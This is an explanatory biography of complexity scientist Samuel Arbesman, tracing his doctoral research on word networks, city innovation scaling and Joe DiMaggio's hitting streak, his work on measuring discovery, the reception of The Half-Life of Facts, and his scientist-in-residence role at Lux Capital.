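# Samuel Arbesman: a professional biography, from computational biology to Lux Capital

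## Education and doctoral research, to 2008

Samuel Arbesman is an American complexity scientist who has written three books about science and technology. As of August 2026, his personal website lists him as a venture partner (an adviser attached to a venture capital firm) at Lux Capital, where he was previously scientist in residence. He also holds an adjunct professorship in the management school of Case Western Reserve University, in Cleveland, and a research fellowship at the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. His doctorate was in computational biology, though his doctoral research dealt with words, cities and baseball.

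Complexity science is the study of systems whose many parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone. In a 2025 interview on the podcast EIR Live, Arbesman gave the examples of bird flocks, ant colonies, the computers that make up the internet, and the living cell.

Network science represents such systems as nodes joined by links, for example people joined by acquaintance, and ignores almost everything else about the nodes. This simplification is crude, but it lets a researcher measure a power grid and a circle of friends in the same way. *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems*, a tutorial by Christensen and Albert from Arbesman's graduate-school years, describes "surprising commonalities" among networks from sociology, physics and biology.

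In a network, a node's degree is the number of links it has. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of links needed to get from one to the other. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. The giant component is the largest set of nodes that are all connected, directly or through other nodes. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described "small-world" networks, which combine high clustering with short paths. In a social network of this kind, most of a person's friends know each other, and a short chain of acquaintances connects that person to a stranger. Strogatz, an applied mathematician at Cornell University, later became Arbesman's doctoral adviser.

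### Brandeis, Santa Fe and Cornell

Arbesman took a BA in computer science and biology at Brandeis University in 2004 and a PhD in computational biology at Cornell in 2008, according to a short biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. The combination suited Arbesman's interest in the origins of life and in modelling biology with mathematics and programs. On EIR Live, Arbesman traced this interest to a grandfather who handed over shopping bags of old science-fiction magazines, to Martin Gardner's columns on recreational mathematics, and to the original *SimCity*, a city-simulation game.

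Arbesman spent one undergraduate summer at the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre in New Mexico best known for complex systems. The institute has brought in undergraduates for ten weeks of summer research since 1993 (Santa Fe Institute, 2023). Arbesman remembers people there who looked at odd phenomena and asked whether fairly simple mathematical rules could generate them. He found that they often could if one abstracted away most of the details, though he added that "the details still matter".

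At Cornell, Arbesman planned to study evolutionary biology. A fellowship programme in nonlinear systems, funded by the National Science Foundation, changed that plan by bringing sociologists, physicists and biologists together. He decided to study the mathematical and computational tools they shared, more than any one of their subjects. His contributor's note to a humorous list from those years, *Human Anatomy Terms That Sound Like Things You Would Go See on a Vacation*, describes him as a doctoral candidate interested in "all types of complex systems".

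According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Arbesman's dissertation was titled *Complex Dynamics of Human Activity: Language, Cities, Collaboration, and Baseball*, and Strogatz was the adviser. In the dissertation, Arbesman describes the degree as Cornell's first PhD in computational biology. The other committee members were Stephen Ellner, an ecologist, and Adam Siepel, a computational geneticist. Arbesman told EIR Live that the finished work had "no biology in it". In Arbesman's account, the committee allowed the project because the biology coursework was done, but warned that Arbesman might be shooting himself in the foot.

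The remark is right about the subject matter, since the dissertation does not study an organism, but it is a little too strong otherwise. The question about cities came directly from a biological law about metabolism, and the study of words ended with speculation about strokes and aphasia.

### Words that sound alike

In *The Structure of Phonological Networks Across Multiple Languages*, Arbesman, Strogatz and Vitevitch (2009) built a network from each of five vocabularies. Each word is a node, and two words are linked if they differ by exactly one phoneme, or distinct sound. *Sand*, for example, is linked to *hand* and *send* by changing a sound, to *sad* and *and* by dropping one, and to *stand* by adding one. Michael Vitevitch, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, had already built such a network for English and found that its structure was unusual. The three researchers wanted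 to know whether that structure was specific to English or common to languages in general.

The other four languages were Spanish, Mandarin, Hawaiian and Basque. *The Resilience of the Phonological Network May Have Implications*, a 2023 paper that looks back on the comparison, describes the choice as an attempt to represent different language families. Basque has no known relatives. The English words came from a 1964 pocket dictionary, the Hawaiian words also from a dictionary, and the rest from larger databases.

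| Language | Words | Share in giant component | Degree correlation between linked words | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,323 | 34% | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Spanish | 122,066 | 37% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Mandarin | 30,086 | 66% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Hawaiian | 2,578 | 55% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Basque | 99,321 | 35% | 0.72 | 0.21 |

Two of these columns have unusual values. In most studied networks, the giant component holds 80 to 90 per cent of the nodes. Here it holds between a third and two thirds, and the remaining words are in smaller groups disconnected from it. The degree correlation, or assortativity, measures whether well-connected nodes tend to link to each other. It is typically 0.1 to 0.3 in social networks and below zero, around −0.1 to −0.2, in biological and technological networks. In the languages, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.76.

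All five networks were also small worlds. Clustering in the English network was thousands of times higher than in a random network of the same size, while paths within the giant component averaged 6.1 steps, compared with 5.8 in the random network.

Next Arbesman and colleagues deleted up to 5 per cent of the words, either at random or starting with the best connected. Many networks withstand random deletions, but paths through them get much longer when the best-connected nodes are removed. In the word networks, neither kind of deletion made much difference. The researchers linked this resilience to how rarely people struggle to find a word (by one estimate, healthy adults make errors in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their speech). They proposed a test on patients with aphasia, who have lost some language through brain damage. They also suggested that the features the networks shared "hint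 at some deeper organization within language".

Later work has weakened that last step. Arbesman and colleagues compared the real networks with ones that had the same number of nodes and links, but with the links placed at random. In *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks* (2018), Brown, Allopenna and colleagues randomised the words instead. They generated vocabularies of nonsense strings, each with the phonemes, approximate size and spread of word lengths of a real language, and linked the strings by the same one-phoneme rule. The nonsense networks showed the same features as the real ones, and Brown and colleagues concluded that these features were "string universals, not language universals".

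A short word such as *cat* has dozens of possible neighbours one sound away, nearly all of them short and many of them real words, whereas *catapult* has almost no real-word neighbours. Any list that mixes short and long strings will therefore produce a densely linked core and scattered islands, even if the strings don't come from a real language. Brown and colleagues worked with English, Spanish, French, Dutch and German, and nobody in this exchange ran the same test on Mandarin, Hawaiian or Basque, but the argument does not depend on the language chosen. The 2009 measurements are still sound, but they are weak evidence of anything deep about human language.

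The rule also leaves out much that affects how people hear words, including how common a word is, the order in which its sounds arrive, and Mandarin's tones, which distinguish otherwise identical words. Because listeners hear the beginning of a word first, *battle* competes with *batter* in their minds more than with *cattle*, yet the network treats both pairs alike.

### Why bigger cities invent more per person

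The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues began studying cities after working on a law about animals. A mammal's metabolic rate grows as its mass to the power 3/4, so a large animal burns less energy per kilogram than a small one. West's team explained this law by the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry energy around a body. In cities, they found that infrastructure grows more slowly than population, while creative and economic output grows faster, which is called superlinear scaling. The number of petrol stations, for example, grows as population to the power 0.77. The exponent is 1.27 for new patents, 1.15 for GDP and 1.12 for total wages, and the average for such quantities is about 1.2.

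With an exponent of 1.2, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3. Output per person therefore rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling.

Nobody had a satisfactory mathematical account of why innovation grows faster than population as cities get larger. Arbesman, the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and Strogatz offered one based on who knows whom in *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008). They arranged a city's inhabitants as the leaves of a tree, in which people belong to households, households to blocks, and blocks to neighbourhoods. At every level, each branch splits into *b* smaller ones. The social distance *d* between two people is the number of levels one has to climb before their branches meet, so housemates are at distance 1.

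A person's creative output is then a sum over distances, and each distance contributes the product of three quantities:

- the chance of knowing any particular person at distance *d*, which shrinks as b^(−αd);
- the number of people at that distance, which grows as b^d;
- the value of one such acquaintance, which goes as b^(βd), where β can be positive, zero or negative.

The product of these is a ring's contribution, which changes by a factor of b^(1 + β − α) with each step outwards. If α is larger than 1 + β, the factor is below one, so the distant rings contribute little and a city's output grows in proportion to its population. If α is smaller, the outermost ring contributes most. A city of *N* people has log_b(N) rings, so each person's output then grows roughly as N^(1 + β − α), and the whole city's as N^(2 + β − α). With α = 1.1 and β = 0.3, the city's exponent is 1.2, and a numerical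 run with those values gave 1.205.

The case β = 0 is the most instructive, because a distant acquaintance is then worth no more than a housemate. With *b* = 2 and α = 0.8, each ring outwards holds twice as many people, and the chance of knowing any one of them falls by a factor of about 1.74, so each ring contains about 1.15 times as many acquaintances as the one before. Doubling the city's population adds one more ring. Big cities do better in this model because they contain more people who are far apart socially, and some of those people meet.

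Arbesman and colleagues took an illustration from sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties. Residents of Boston's West End had many close friendships but few connections between cliques, and they failed to organise against the demolition of their neighbourhood. In Charlestown, where Granovetter saw richer connections between groups, residents organised successfully.

The model has two adjustable numbers, α and β, and for large cities only the difference between them affects the exponent. With β at zero, the model allows any exponent between 1 and 2. The measured exponents all fall within a small part of that range, and the model gives no reason to expect 1.2 in particular. In the dissertation, Arbesman reported an indirect estimate that β is close to zero, which helps because it leaves only α free. The dissertation's fourth subject, scientific collaboration, is a natural place for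 such an estimate because it also concerns what people gain by working together.

When the three researchers replaced the exponential functions for all three quantities with straight-line functions, the resulting curve still looked like a power law, with an exponent of 1.13. This makes the mechanism more robust, but also means the real data might not follow a power law at all.

The model puts everyone in a single hierarchy, though real people belong to several (family, employer, street), and it ignores ties outside the city. It also does not account for two rival explanations raised in the paper, that large cities may attract more educated people or more people passing through with fresh ideas. Arbesman and colleagues held that a good model must be testable to be more than "a pleasant story", and theirs met that standard. To decide between the explanations, they proposed comparing social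 ties in cities that produce more patents than their size predicts with ties in cities that produce fewer, but they had not made this comparison by 2008.

### Joe DiMaggio's streak

In the summer of 1941, Joe DiMaggio of the New York Yankees got at least one hit in 56 consecutive games. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that the record was almost unreachably far ahead of its challengers, whose streaks reached 44 games, and others have called it the one record in baseball that statistically should never have happened. The investment writer Michael Mauboussin raised the question of the streak with Arbesman and Strogatz, with finance also in mind. Bill Miller's mutual fund had beaten the S&P 500 for fifteen years running, which posed the same problem of telling skill from luck.

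In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Joe DiMaggio and Streaks in Baseball* (2008), Arbesman and Strogatz simulated the history of baseball 10,000 times, using season records from 1871 to 2004. For each player and season, they computed *p*, the chance of a hit in one plate appearance, and *n*, the average number of plate appearances per game. The chance of at least one hit in a game is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a batter with *p* = 0.3 and four appearances a game gets a hit in about 76 per cent of games. Each simulation used these probabilities to determine at random whether a player got a hit in each game of every qualifying season, then recorded the longest hitting streak in all of baseball.

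In the simplest version, 49 per cent of the simulated histories contained a streak of at least 56 games, partly because Ross Barnes played only 60 games in 1873 and had a 94.6 per cent chance of a hit in each. Other versions, which let the chances vary from game to game or required more plate appearances, gave 38 to 49 per cent. Using only the seasons from 1905 onwards cut the figure to 18 per cent. Gould's gap was unremarkable too, since in nearly 20 per cent of the simplest histories the record beat the runner-up by at least 12 games, as DiMaggio's does.

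A 56-game hitting streak was quite likely to occur at some point in baseball history, but very unlikely to come from DiMaggio in 1941. He had an 81 per cent chance of a hit in each game that year, so the odds of his hitting in every game of any particular 56-game stretch were about one in 130,000. But there were thousands of player-seasons in which someone could have had such a streak. In the simulations, the record was set most often in 1894, when Hugh Duffy batted .440, and years no more favourable than 1941 produced only about 5 per cent of the records.

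Arbesman and Strogatz first published the result in the *New York Times* on 30 March 2008 as "A Journey to Baseball's Alternate Universe". It was an early piece of Arbesman's popular writing, which later included *The Half-Life of Facts*.

Arbesman and Strogatz called their model "extremely crude". It does not account for the opposing pitcher, and it overestimates the number of streaks in the thirties by about half, though it does well for those between 40 and 49 games. One possible cause is that it uses an average for plate appearances. If the batter above alternates between three and five appearances instead of always getting four, the chance of a hit per game drops only from 76 to about 74 per cent, but the chance of a given 56-game run falls by nearly four fifths. They did vary the odds from game to game, by up to 10 or 20 per cent in either direction, but uneven appearances lower the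 odds in some games by more than they raise them in others.

The model also assumes that games are independent, so that a hit in one game does not change the chance of a hit in the next. Trent McCotter challenged this assumption in *Hitting Streaks Don't Obey Your Rules* (2009), which quotes the *Times* article as an example of the mistake. McCotter shuffled the order of each player's games within a season. If games were independent, the shuffled seasons should have contained about as many long streaks as the real ones. They contained fewer, so something (confidence, a change of approach at the plate, a run of weak pitching) seems to prolong real streaks. Arbesman and Strogatz knew of the result before it was published and reported it in their own paper, along with basketball research that had found no such effect.

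If McCotter is right, long streaks are more likely than a coin-toss model predicts. That would support the claim that a 56-game streak was not so improbable, but undermine the method used to reach it. Uneven plate appearances make long streaks less likely, and neither paper determines which effect is larger. *Some people have all the luck* (2015), a mathematics paper that uses similar reasoning to ask whether a man with 57 lottery wins was honest, calls the conclusions about DiMaggio "equivocal".

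## Harvard, the Kauffman Foundation and The Half-Life of Facts

After his doctorate, Arbesman became a postdoctoral fellow with Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist who studies social networks. Christakis's group was part of the Department of Health Care Policy at Harvard Medical School, but little of Arbesman's work there concerned health care. According to the group's website, he used network science and applied mathematics to study innovation, scientific discovery and prosocial behaviour.

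His papers from those years list a second affiliation, Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which he had by early 2010. He kept this affiliation after the postdoc ended. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, still described him as a fellow of the institute in 2012, when he was already a senior scholar at the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation.

### Measuring discoveries instead of papers

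Scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, has traditionally meant counting publications. It grew quickly after 1947, when the mathematician Derek de Solla Price agreed to store a set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* at home. Price stacked the volumes in order and noticed that the heights of the stacks followed an exponential curve. Later researchers also counted citations and co-authors. These counts show which scientists' work others use, but reveal little about what those scientists found or how hard it was to find.

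In *Eurekometrics*, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) proposed measuring discoveries themselves. They suggested measuring properties of the thing discovered, such as its physical size or the information it contains, and properties of the search, such as the money, time and effort it took.

Their example was the genetic code. In the 1960s biologists worked out what each codon, a sequence of three genetic letters, stands for. A traditional study would map the citations among the biologists' papers. Arbesman and Christakis suggested calculating the entropy of each codon, which is lower for a repetitive one such as AAA than for a mixed one such as ACG. They then suggested checking whether low-entropy codons could be deciphered by more kinds of experiment than high-entropy ones.

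Arbesman and Christakis expected automated science to supply most of the data. Sky surveys and automated asteroid searches produce findings before anyone writes a paper about them. A new asteroid, for example, gets a catalogue entry with a date and an orbit, and doesn't need an article. They expected similar records from automated drug discovery, chemical synthesis and theorem proving, and from projects such as Galaxy Zoo and Foldit, in which volunteers classify galaxies and fold proteins.

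This approach works best for discoveries of countable things with a measurable property, such as the diameter of an asteroid. Natural selection and theorems have no comparable measurement. Arbesman and Christakis acknowledged much of this. They thought the hardest problem was deciding what counts as a discovery, and they saw no easy way to measure a new method in a computational field.

### How discovery gets harder

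Their main existing example was Arbesman's own *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009), which treated the pace of discovery as depending on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. Occasionally, difficulty grows enough to stop discovery altogether. Anatomists, for example, have found no major organ since Ivar Sandström found the human parathyroid gland in 1880.

Arbesman used size as a proxy for how easy something is to discover, since large asteroids and mammals should be easier to find than small ones. For chemical elements he reversed the rule, because heavy elements tend to be rare or unstable. He then averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential decay to the averages. The halving times below are calculated from his decay rates.

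| Field | Measure of ease | Period | Decay per year | Time to halve | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | Mean diameter | 1802–2008 | 0.0250 | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammal species | Mean body mass | 1760–2003 | 0.0258 | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Chemical elements | Mean inverse atomic weight | 1669–2006 | 0.00748 | 93 years | 0.35 |

R² is the share of the year-to-year variation that the fitted curve accounts for. Only the asteroids follow their curve closely. The curves for mammals and elements leave about two thirds of the variation unexplained, possibly because discovery also depends on things other than size or weight. A large mammal can live somewhere remote, for example, and chemists isolated helium, the second-lightest element, only in 1895. Arbesman also pointed out that most mammals are small, so the trend may partly reflect what was left to find.

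Arbesman calculated the number of discoveries by multiplying ease by scientific output, which he assumed followed an S-shaped logistic curve, growing fast and then levelling off. Zoologists have described roughly 250 new mammal species per decade over the long run, even as the newly described species got smaller on average, so in this model extra effort has roughly offset the extra difficulty. However, Arbesman mistakenly fitted the model, which gives discoveries per unit of time, to the running total of species. His formula eventually falls, which a running total cannot do, so the good fit he reported for mammals is not much evidence for the model.

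*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) models the same data using a different mechanism. It treats species, elements and planets as coupons that an explorer is trying to collect. In the simplest version of the coupon-collector problem, a collector who owns 90 of 100 equally common coupons gets a new one only once in ten tries on average. Discovery then slows because of duplicates, even if no item is harder to find than any other.

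### A date for an Earth-like planet

If discoveries follow regular curves, it should be possible to predict a discovery by extending its curve. In *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet*, Arbesman and Laughlin (2010) tried this for a planet with about the mass of Earth. Gregory Laughlin was an astronomer at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

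They gave each known planet outside the solar system a habitability score between 0 and 1. The score is the product of three parts, one for mass and two for temperature at different distances from the star, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. The temperature parts are nearly yes-or-no tests, and a planet passes if its temperature is between about −25 and 125 °C. The upper limit is so high because it applies where the star is directly overhead. The mass part falls off more gradually. By their formula, a planet of two Earth masses gets about 0.8 and one of ten Earth masses about 0.0005.

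Most of the 370 planets scored zero. The best, Gliese 581 d, scored about 0.01.

The forecast came from a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the answer depends on which planets astronomers happened to find. Astronomers knew only a minimum mass for planets detected through the wobble of their star, because they could not tell how the orbit was tilted, so each run began by drawing a random tilt. It then drew 370 planets from the list, allowing repeats, took the best score in each year and fitted a logistic curve to those scores. The run's prediction was the date at which the curve reached 0.999.

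Across 10,000 runs, the median date was early May 2011. The chance of a discovery was two thirds by the end of 2013 and 75 per cent by 2020, but it did not reach 95 per cent until 2264.

The predicted month looks far more precise than the data allow. The records gave only the year of each discovery, so Arbesman and Laughlin placed every planet in the middle of its year. Narrowing the temperature range moved the answer to May 2010, which had already passed. In the one run they printed as an example, the curve climbs from 0.01 to 0.999 in about five months, all of it after the last data point. They acknowledged that the fits were extremely sensitive to their starting values, and that the method gave no date when they used only the 62 planets found by watching stars dim.

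On 29 September 2010, shortly before the paper's formal publication, American astronomers announced Gliese 581g, an apparently habitable planet, and Physics World suggested that Arbesman and Laughlin had been "a bit too pessimistic" in their forecast. Other astronomers immediately challenged the discovery. Its discoverers later defended it, and Universe Today's *Exoplanet Gliese 581g Makes the Top 5* reported that the planet had gone to the top of a catalogue of habitable worlds, but most astronomers now attribute the signal to activity on the star.

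No planet of the kind described had been confirmed by the end of May 2011. By February 2024 the Habitable Worlds Catalog listed 69 potentially habitable planets, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, but its criteria allow planets of up to ten Earth masses, and Arbesman and Laughlin's formula all but rules out planets that massive. The headline date was wrong, but the forecast as a whole is much harder to fault because it gave a one-in-four chance that the discovery would come after 2020.

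### Out of academia

During the postdoc, Arbesman began writing essays for the Ideas section of the *Boston Globe*, and he later wrote some pieces for *The Atlantic*. He liked combining subjects for general readers in ways that academic journals rarely allow; one essay was about fractals and the movies. He also started a book on how knowledge changes.

He still applied for faculty jobs. At one interview, he told EIR Live, a dean said they liked him but asked, "how would you fit into our department?" Arbesman took this as a sign that academia might not suit him. The question was reasonable, since the paper on ease of discovery uses data from zoology, chemistry and astronomy, and a department in any of those fields was unlikely to hire someone for that kind of work.

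Arbesman had already seen departmental boundaries keep researchers from learning about each other's work. On a mailing list for network scientists, someone would regularly ask how to measure some property of a network, and someone else would reply that sociologists had solved the problem thirty years earlier.

Arbesman joined the Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City philanthropy concerned with entrepreneurship, innovation and education, as a senior scholar in what was then its research and policy division. He has compared the division to an in-house think tank. Gardner wrote in *There Are No Eternal Facts*, a 2012 profile for Arbesman's old university, Brandeis, that Arbesman spent much of his time at the foundation working out how to apply science to practical problems. One result was a 2012 report on turnover in the Fortune 500, written with a colleague, Dane Stangler. Arbesman also kept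 a blog at *Wired*. The job gave him his first look at start-ups and venture capital, from the outside, and he was working there when *The Half-Life of Facts* came out.

### Knowledge with a half-life

*The Half-Life of Facts* appeared in October 2012. In it, Arbesman uses "fact" to mean any bit of knowledge that a person or society holds. In a passage quoted by Porchlight Books, he writes that people would like their facts to be objectively true, but "that's not always the case".

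Arbesman argues in the book that such knowledge grows and decays at measurable rates. He builds on Price, who estimated in 1960 that scientific knowledge had been growing by 4.7 per cent a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every fifteen years. Doubling times vary by field, and Havis, in *Book review*, for the *South China Morning Post*, cites the book's figures of 87 years for medicine and hygiene, 63 for mathematics and 35 for chemistry.

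Arbesman compares the decay of knowledge to radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will break down, but half the atoms in a lump will do so in a predictable time. Similarly, he argues, nobody can predict which finding will be overturned next, but findings across a whole field are overturned at a steady rate.

People are bad at keeping up with changing facts, especially those Arbesman calls mesofacts, which change over years or decades. People expect the weather to change and the number of continents to stay the same. The world's population changes at a rate between the two, and people tend to learn the figure once at school and never update it. Arbesman remembers hearing about a man in finance who still thought there were four or five billion people.

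Knowledge can also exist without anyone noticing. The information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that one paper may show that A implies B, and another that B implies C, while nobody has read both. He searched a medical database for such pairs and found a possible link between fish oil and a circulatory disorder. The book also discusses streptokinase, a drug for heart attacks. A large trial showed in 1988 that it worked, but researchers who combined the earlier trials found that the evidence was already sufficient in 1973.

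Arbesman's clearest evidence for decay comes from liver medicine. For *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999, most of them in *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. They copied from each abstract the one conclusion that best summed up the findings. Six liver specialists then judged whether each conclusion was still true, obsolete but not false, or false, without knowing who wrote it or when and where it had appeared.

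In 2000 they rated 285 conclusions true, 91 obsolete and 98 false. Poynard and colleagues analysed these verdicts as if studying the survival of patients, counting both "obsolete" and "false" as deaths, and calculated a half-life of 45 years. To their surprise, conclusions reached with better methods did not last longer. In randomised trials, 68 per cent of negative conclusions (mostly that a treatment made no difference) survived for fifty years, compared with 14 per cent of positive ones.

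In his Reason review, *Half of the Facts You Know Are Probably Wrong*, Ronald Bailey found this example persuasive but wanted more like it. *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) refers to another, a study of surgery that also gave a figure of 45 years.

A half-life in the physicist's sense, though, requires a constant risk of decay as well as a halfway point. *The Half-Life of Facts*, a chemistry educator's review in ChemEd X, noted how flexibly Arbesman uses the term, and the liver figures support this. With a constant risk and a half-life of 45 years, 73 per cent of conclusions should survive for 20 years and 46 per cent for 50. In the 2010 analysis, 85 per cent survived for 20 years. *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* (Clough, 2002) reports that only 26 per cent survived for 50 years in the original analysis.

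The method caused part of this steepening. The original study timed every failure as if it had happened in 2000, so a finding from 1950 that doctors had abandoned by 1960 counted as lasting fifty years. For the 2010 paper, the researchers estimated when each conclusion had failed. The half-life stayed at 45 years, and the losses still sped up: 15 per cent of conclusions failed in their first twenty years, and almost 40 per cent of the rest in the next twenty. But the researchers could follow only papers from before 1970 for that long, so the cause may be weaker early research rather than the age of the findings.

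The specialists also revisited their verdicts in 2009. At the rate Arbesman cites, about 37 of the 285 true conclusions should have failed in those nine years, but only three did. That count probably understates the real change, because the specialists were revising old judgements (several of them their own) and a verdict changed only if three of the five agreed. Still, the result suggests that the 45-year figure depends a good deal on how one asks the question.

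The study at the centre of the book found that most conclusions still held after twenty years, but popular versions made much stronger claims. Scientific American's short recommendation, *The Half Life of Facts*, repeated the medical-school saying that half of what students learn will be wrong within five years. Gardner warned medical students that almost all of what they learned would need updating or discarding in that time.

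### False, outdated or merely refined

Kirkus Reviews called *The Half-Life of Facts* "absorbing and approachable", and Penguin Random House quotes Bloomberg placing it among the year's best science books. Reviewers' main objection was that Arbesman puts too much under one heading.

*What are the chances this headline will still be true in 10 years?* (Asher, 2013) was the most thorough review. Matt Asher, who writes about statistics, liked the thesis but had hoped for a proper analysis of why some facts last longer than others. He objected that the book treats the correction of "brontosaurus" to "apatosaurus" as a change in the facts, although it concerns only a name. He also criticized the book for moving from scientific findings to the speed of computer chips without saying which facts are changing, and pointed out that Arbesman reports the result of a computer simulation as if it were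 a finding about real social networks. Havis thought the book was more about information than facts.

The liver study has the same problem. Nearly half of the conclusions that "died" were obsolete rather than false. A treatment based on an obsolete finding may still work, though a better one exists, whereas one based on a false finding may be useless or harmful. Arbesman is open about this distinction, and in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Half-life of Facts*, he describes the 45 years as the time for half the findings to be disproved or go out of date. But in the subtitle he says that everything we know has an expiration date, and the half-life would be considerably longer if only false conclusions counted.

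Some changes to facts are refinements. In *The half life of a fact*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers argued about whether an element's atomic weight can change. One reader who had thought it was fixed conceded that it is an average over the isotopes found on Earth, and that scientists' data on the mixture change. Such a revision may alter a decimal place, which is very different from discovering that human cells have 46 chromosomes and not 48, the number Arbesman's grandfather learned as a dentist.

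Arbesman has answered most of this, most fully in *Do facts have an expiration date?*, a 2025 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He called the liver half-life "maybe" still "somewhat metaphorical". On refinement, he agreed with Isaac Asimov, who wrote that people who thought the Earth was a sphere were wrong, but much less wrong than people who thought it was flat. On this view, science gets closer to the truth, and most of the upheaval happens at the frontier, where scientists know least. Scientists sometimes overturn well-established knowledge too, as they did with the chromosome count.

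Greenberg suggested a model in which each fact has, say, a 1 per cent chance of being overturned every year, except for a core of facts that are correct and will never be overturned. Arbesman accepted this with caveats. This was a significant concession, because a field with a permanent core has no fixed half-life. Its losses slow as the weak findings drop out, and if the core makes up more than half of the field, the field never loses half of its facts.

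Arbesman admitted that he "collapses" several categories of change. His reason was that they look the same to a person whose knowledge is out of date. Someone who learned as a child that dinosaurs were grey-green reptiles, that Pluto was a planet and that there were five billion people has to correct all three beliefs, even though the first changed because of new evidence, the second because of a new definition and the third because of population growth.

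That is a good defence of the book's practical advice to keep checking what one learned long ago. It is a weaker defence of the claim about measurable rates, because a single rate for such different changes does not measure how badly a particular belief has aged. Bailey also doubted some of the practical advice. Arbesman recommends memorising less and looking things up online, and Bailey replied that if even the scientific literature is full of errors, the internet is hardly safer.

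Critics of science could use the argument to dismiss any finding they dislike. Asked about climate change in an interview that Newsroom Panama reposted as *When facts stop being facts*, Arbesman said people should not be overly sceptical of something many studies support. He told Greenberg that people too often jump from "we don't fully understand it" to "we don't understand anything", and that scientific knowledge is better thought of as a draft.

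In the 2012 book, Arbesman doubted that scientists would do much to repeat each other's experiments, since they get little credit for it. Psychologists and others have since done so on a large scale, and Arbesman said he was "gratified to be proven wrong". Greenberg estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the psychology results from one period failed to hold up.

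## Overcomplicated and the scientist-in-residence role at Lux Capital

After leaving the Kauffman Foundation, Arbesman worked on a second book, *Overcomplicated*, about technologies that even their makers do not fully understand. Once the book was far enough along, he began looking for a job. He recalled on EIR Live that he had worried he had become a "weird, hyper generalist", so far from any particular expertise that no organisation would have a use for him.

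Arbesman's years at Kauffman had led him to think venture capital might suit a generalist. He already knew Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of Lux Capital, and had been helping the firm with ideas. Lux invests in young science and technology companies. He and Wolfe came up with the post of scientist in residence, initially as an experiment.

Arbesman became scientist in residence at Lux Capital in 2015, most likely in the second half of the year. The firm says he held the post for nearly eleven years, and he had left it by August 2026. Riskgaming's *Samuel Arbesman on his new book, The Magic of Code*, a podcast episode from June 2025, puts his time at the firm at "nearly a decade". He was still working on *Overcomplicated* on 8 July 2015, and by July 2016 he was using the scientist-in-residence title in print.

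### Upstream and downstream

When Arbesman contacted people with similar titles at other firms, he found that they all did completely different things. An older Lux Capital staff page, *Samuel Arbesman, PhD*, says only that he "leads the exploration of the science and technology landscape".

By his own account, Arbesman worked on either side of Lux's investments rather than making them. Downstream, he looked for people and ideas that could help companies Lux had already funded. He spent much more of his time upstream, getting to know fields and communities before they offered anything to fund, though some never would. For example, he called the "poetic web", a loose group of people who make odd, playful websites, a poor investment, but he wanted Lux to know the people involved. *Experimenting with Scientific Organizational Structure*, a set of notes on a 2021 interview, quotes his description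 of the job as "essentially an import-export business of ideas and people".

Arbesman kept a list of topics on an online board and sometimes switched between them every hour. To learn about a new field, he asked each person he spoke to who else he should talk to. When they began recommending people he had already contacted, he knew roughly where the field's boundaries were, even if he did not yet understand it well. He also asked academics to send him anyone in their labs who seemed unsure about staying in academia.

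Arbesman had expected his knowledge of several scientific fields to set him apart. It helped, but he told EIR Live that "the real coin of the realm" in venture capital was the depth and breadth of a person's network. He had feared that moving between universities, philanthropy and popular writing had made him unemployable, but it had also introduced him to people who would not otherwise have met.

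He defends this kind of work with an idea from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. When a problem has a huge number of possible solutions, heading straight for the goal often fails. Collecting interesting "stepping stones" and combining them later can work better. An organisation whose staff are all busy with specialised tasks has no time for this, so Arbesman thinks it should employ a few people outside its main functions. He admitted that he might be using this argument to justify his own unsystematic habits.

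The argument is hard to test at Lux, because an introduction may lead years later to an investment that somebody else makes. The firm kept the post for nearly eleven years, so it presumably found the work useful. It is less clear whether other firms would. Arbesman believes almost none would know what to do with him, and he advises people against taking such a job if they have to keep persuading the employer that the role is needed. People in that position may depend on a single patron, who can leave or change their mind.

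Arbesman also held two outside affiliations during these years. The Long Now Foundation lists him as a research fellow, and he was a senior fellow at Silicon Flatirons, the technology policy centre in Colorado. Neither organisation's biography of him describes his duties.

### Novelists, founders and a podcast

As one experiment at Lux, Arbesman introduced science fiction authors to start-up founders. He reasoned that novelists are used to thinking about a technology's social, ethical and legal consequences together, whereas founders have to concentrate on making their companies succeed. He called the results "very hit or miss", though he enjoyed even the misses, and by 2025 he was doing it less.

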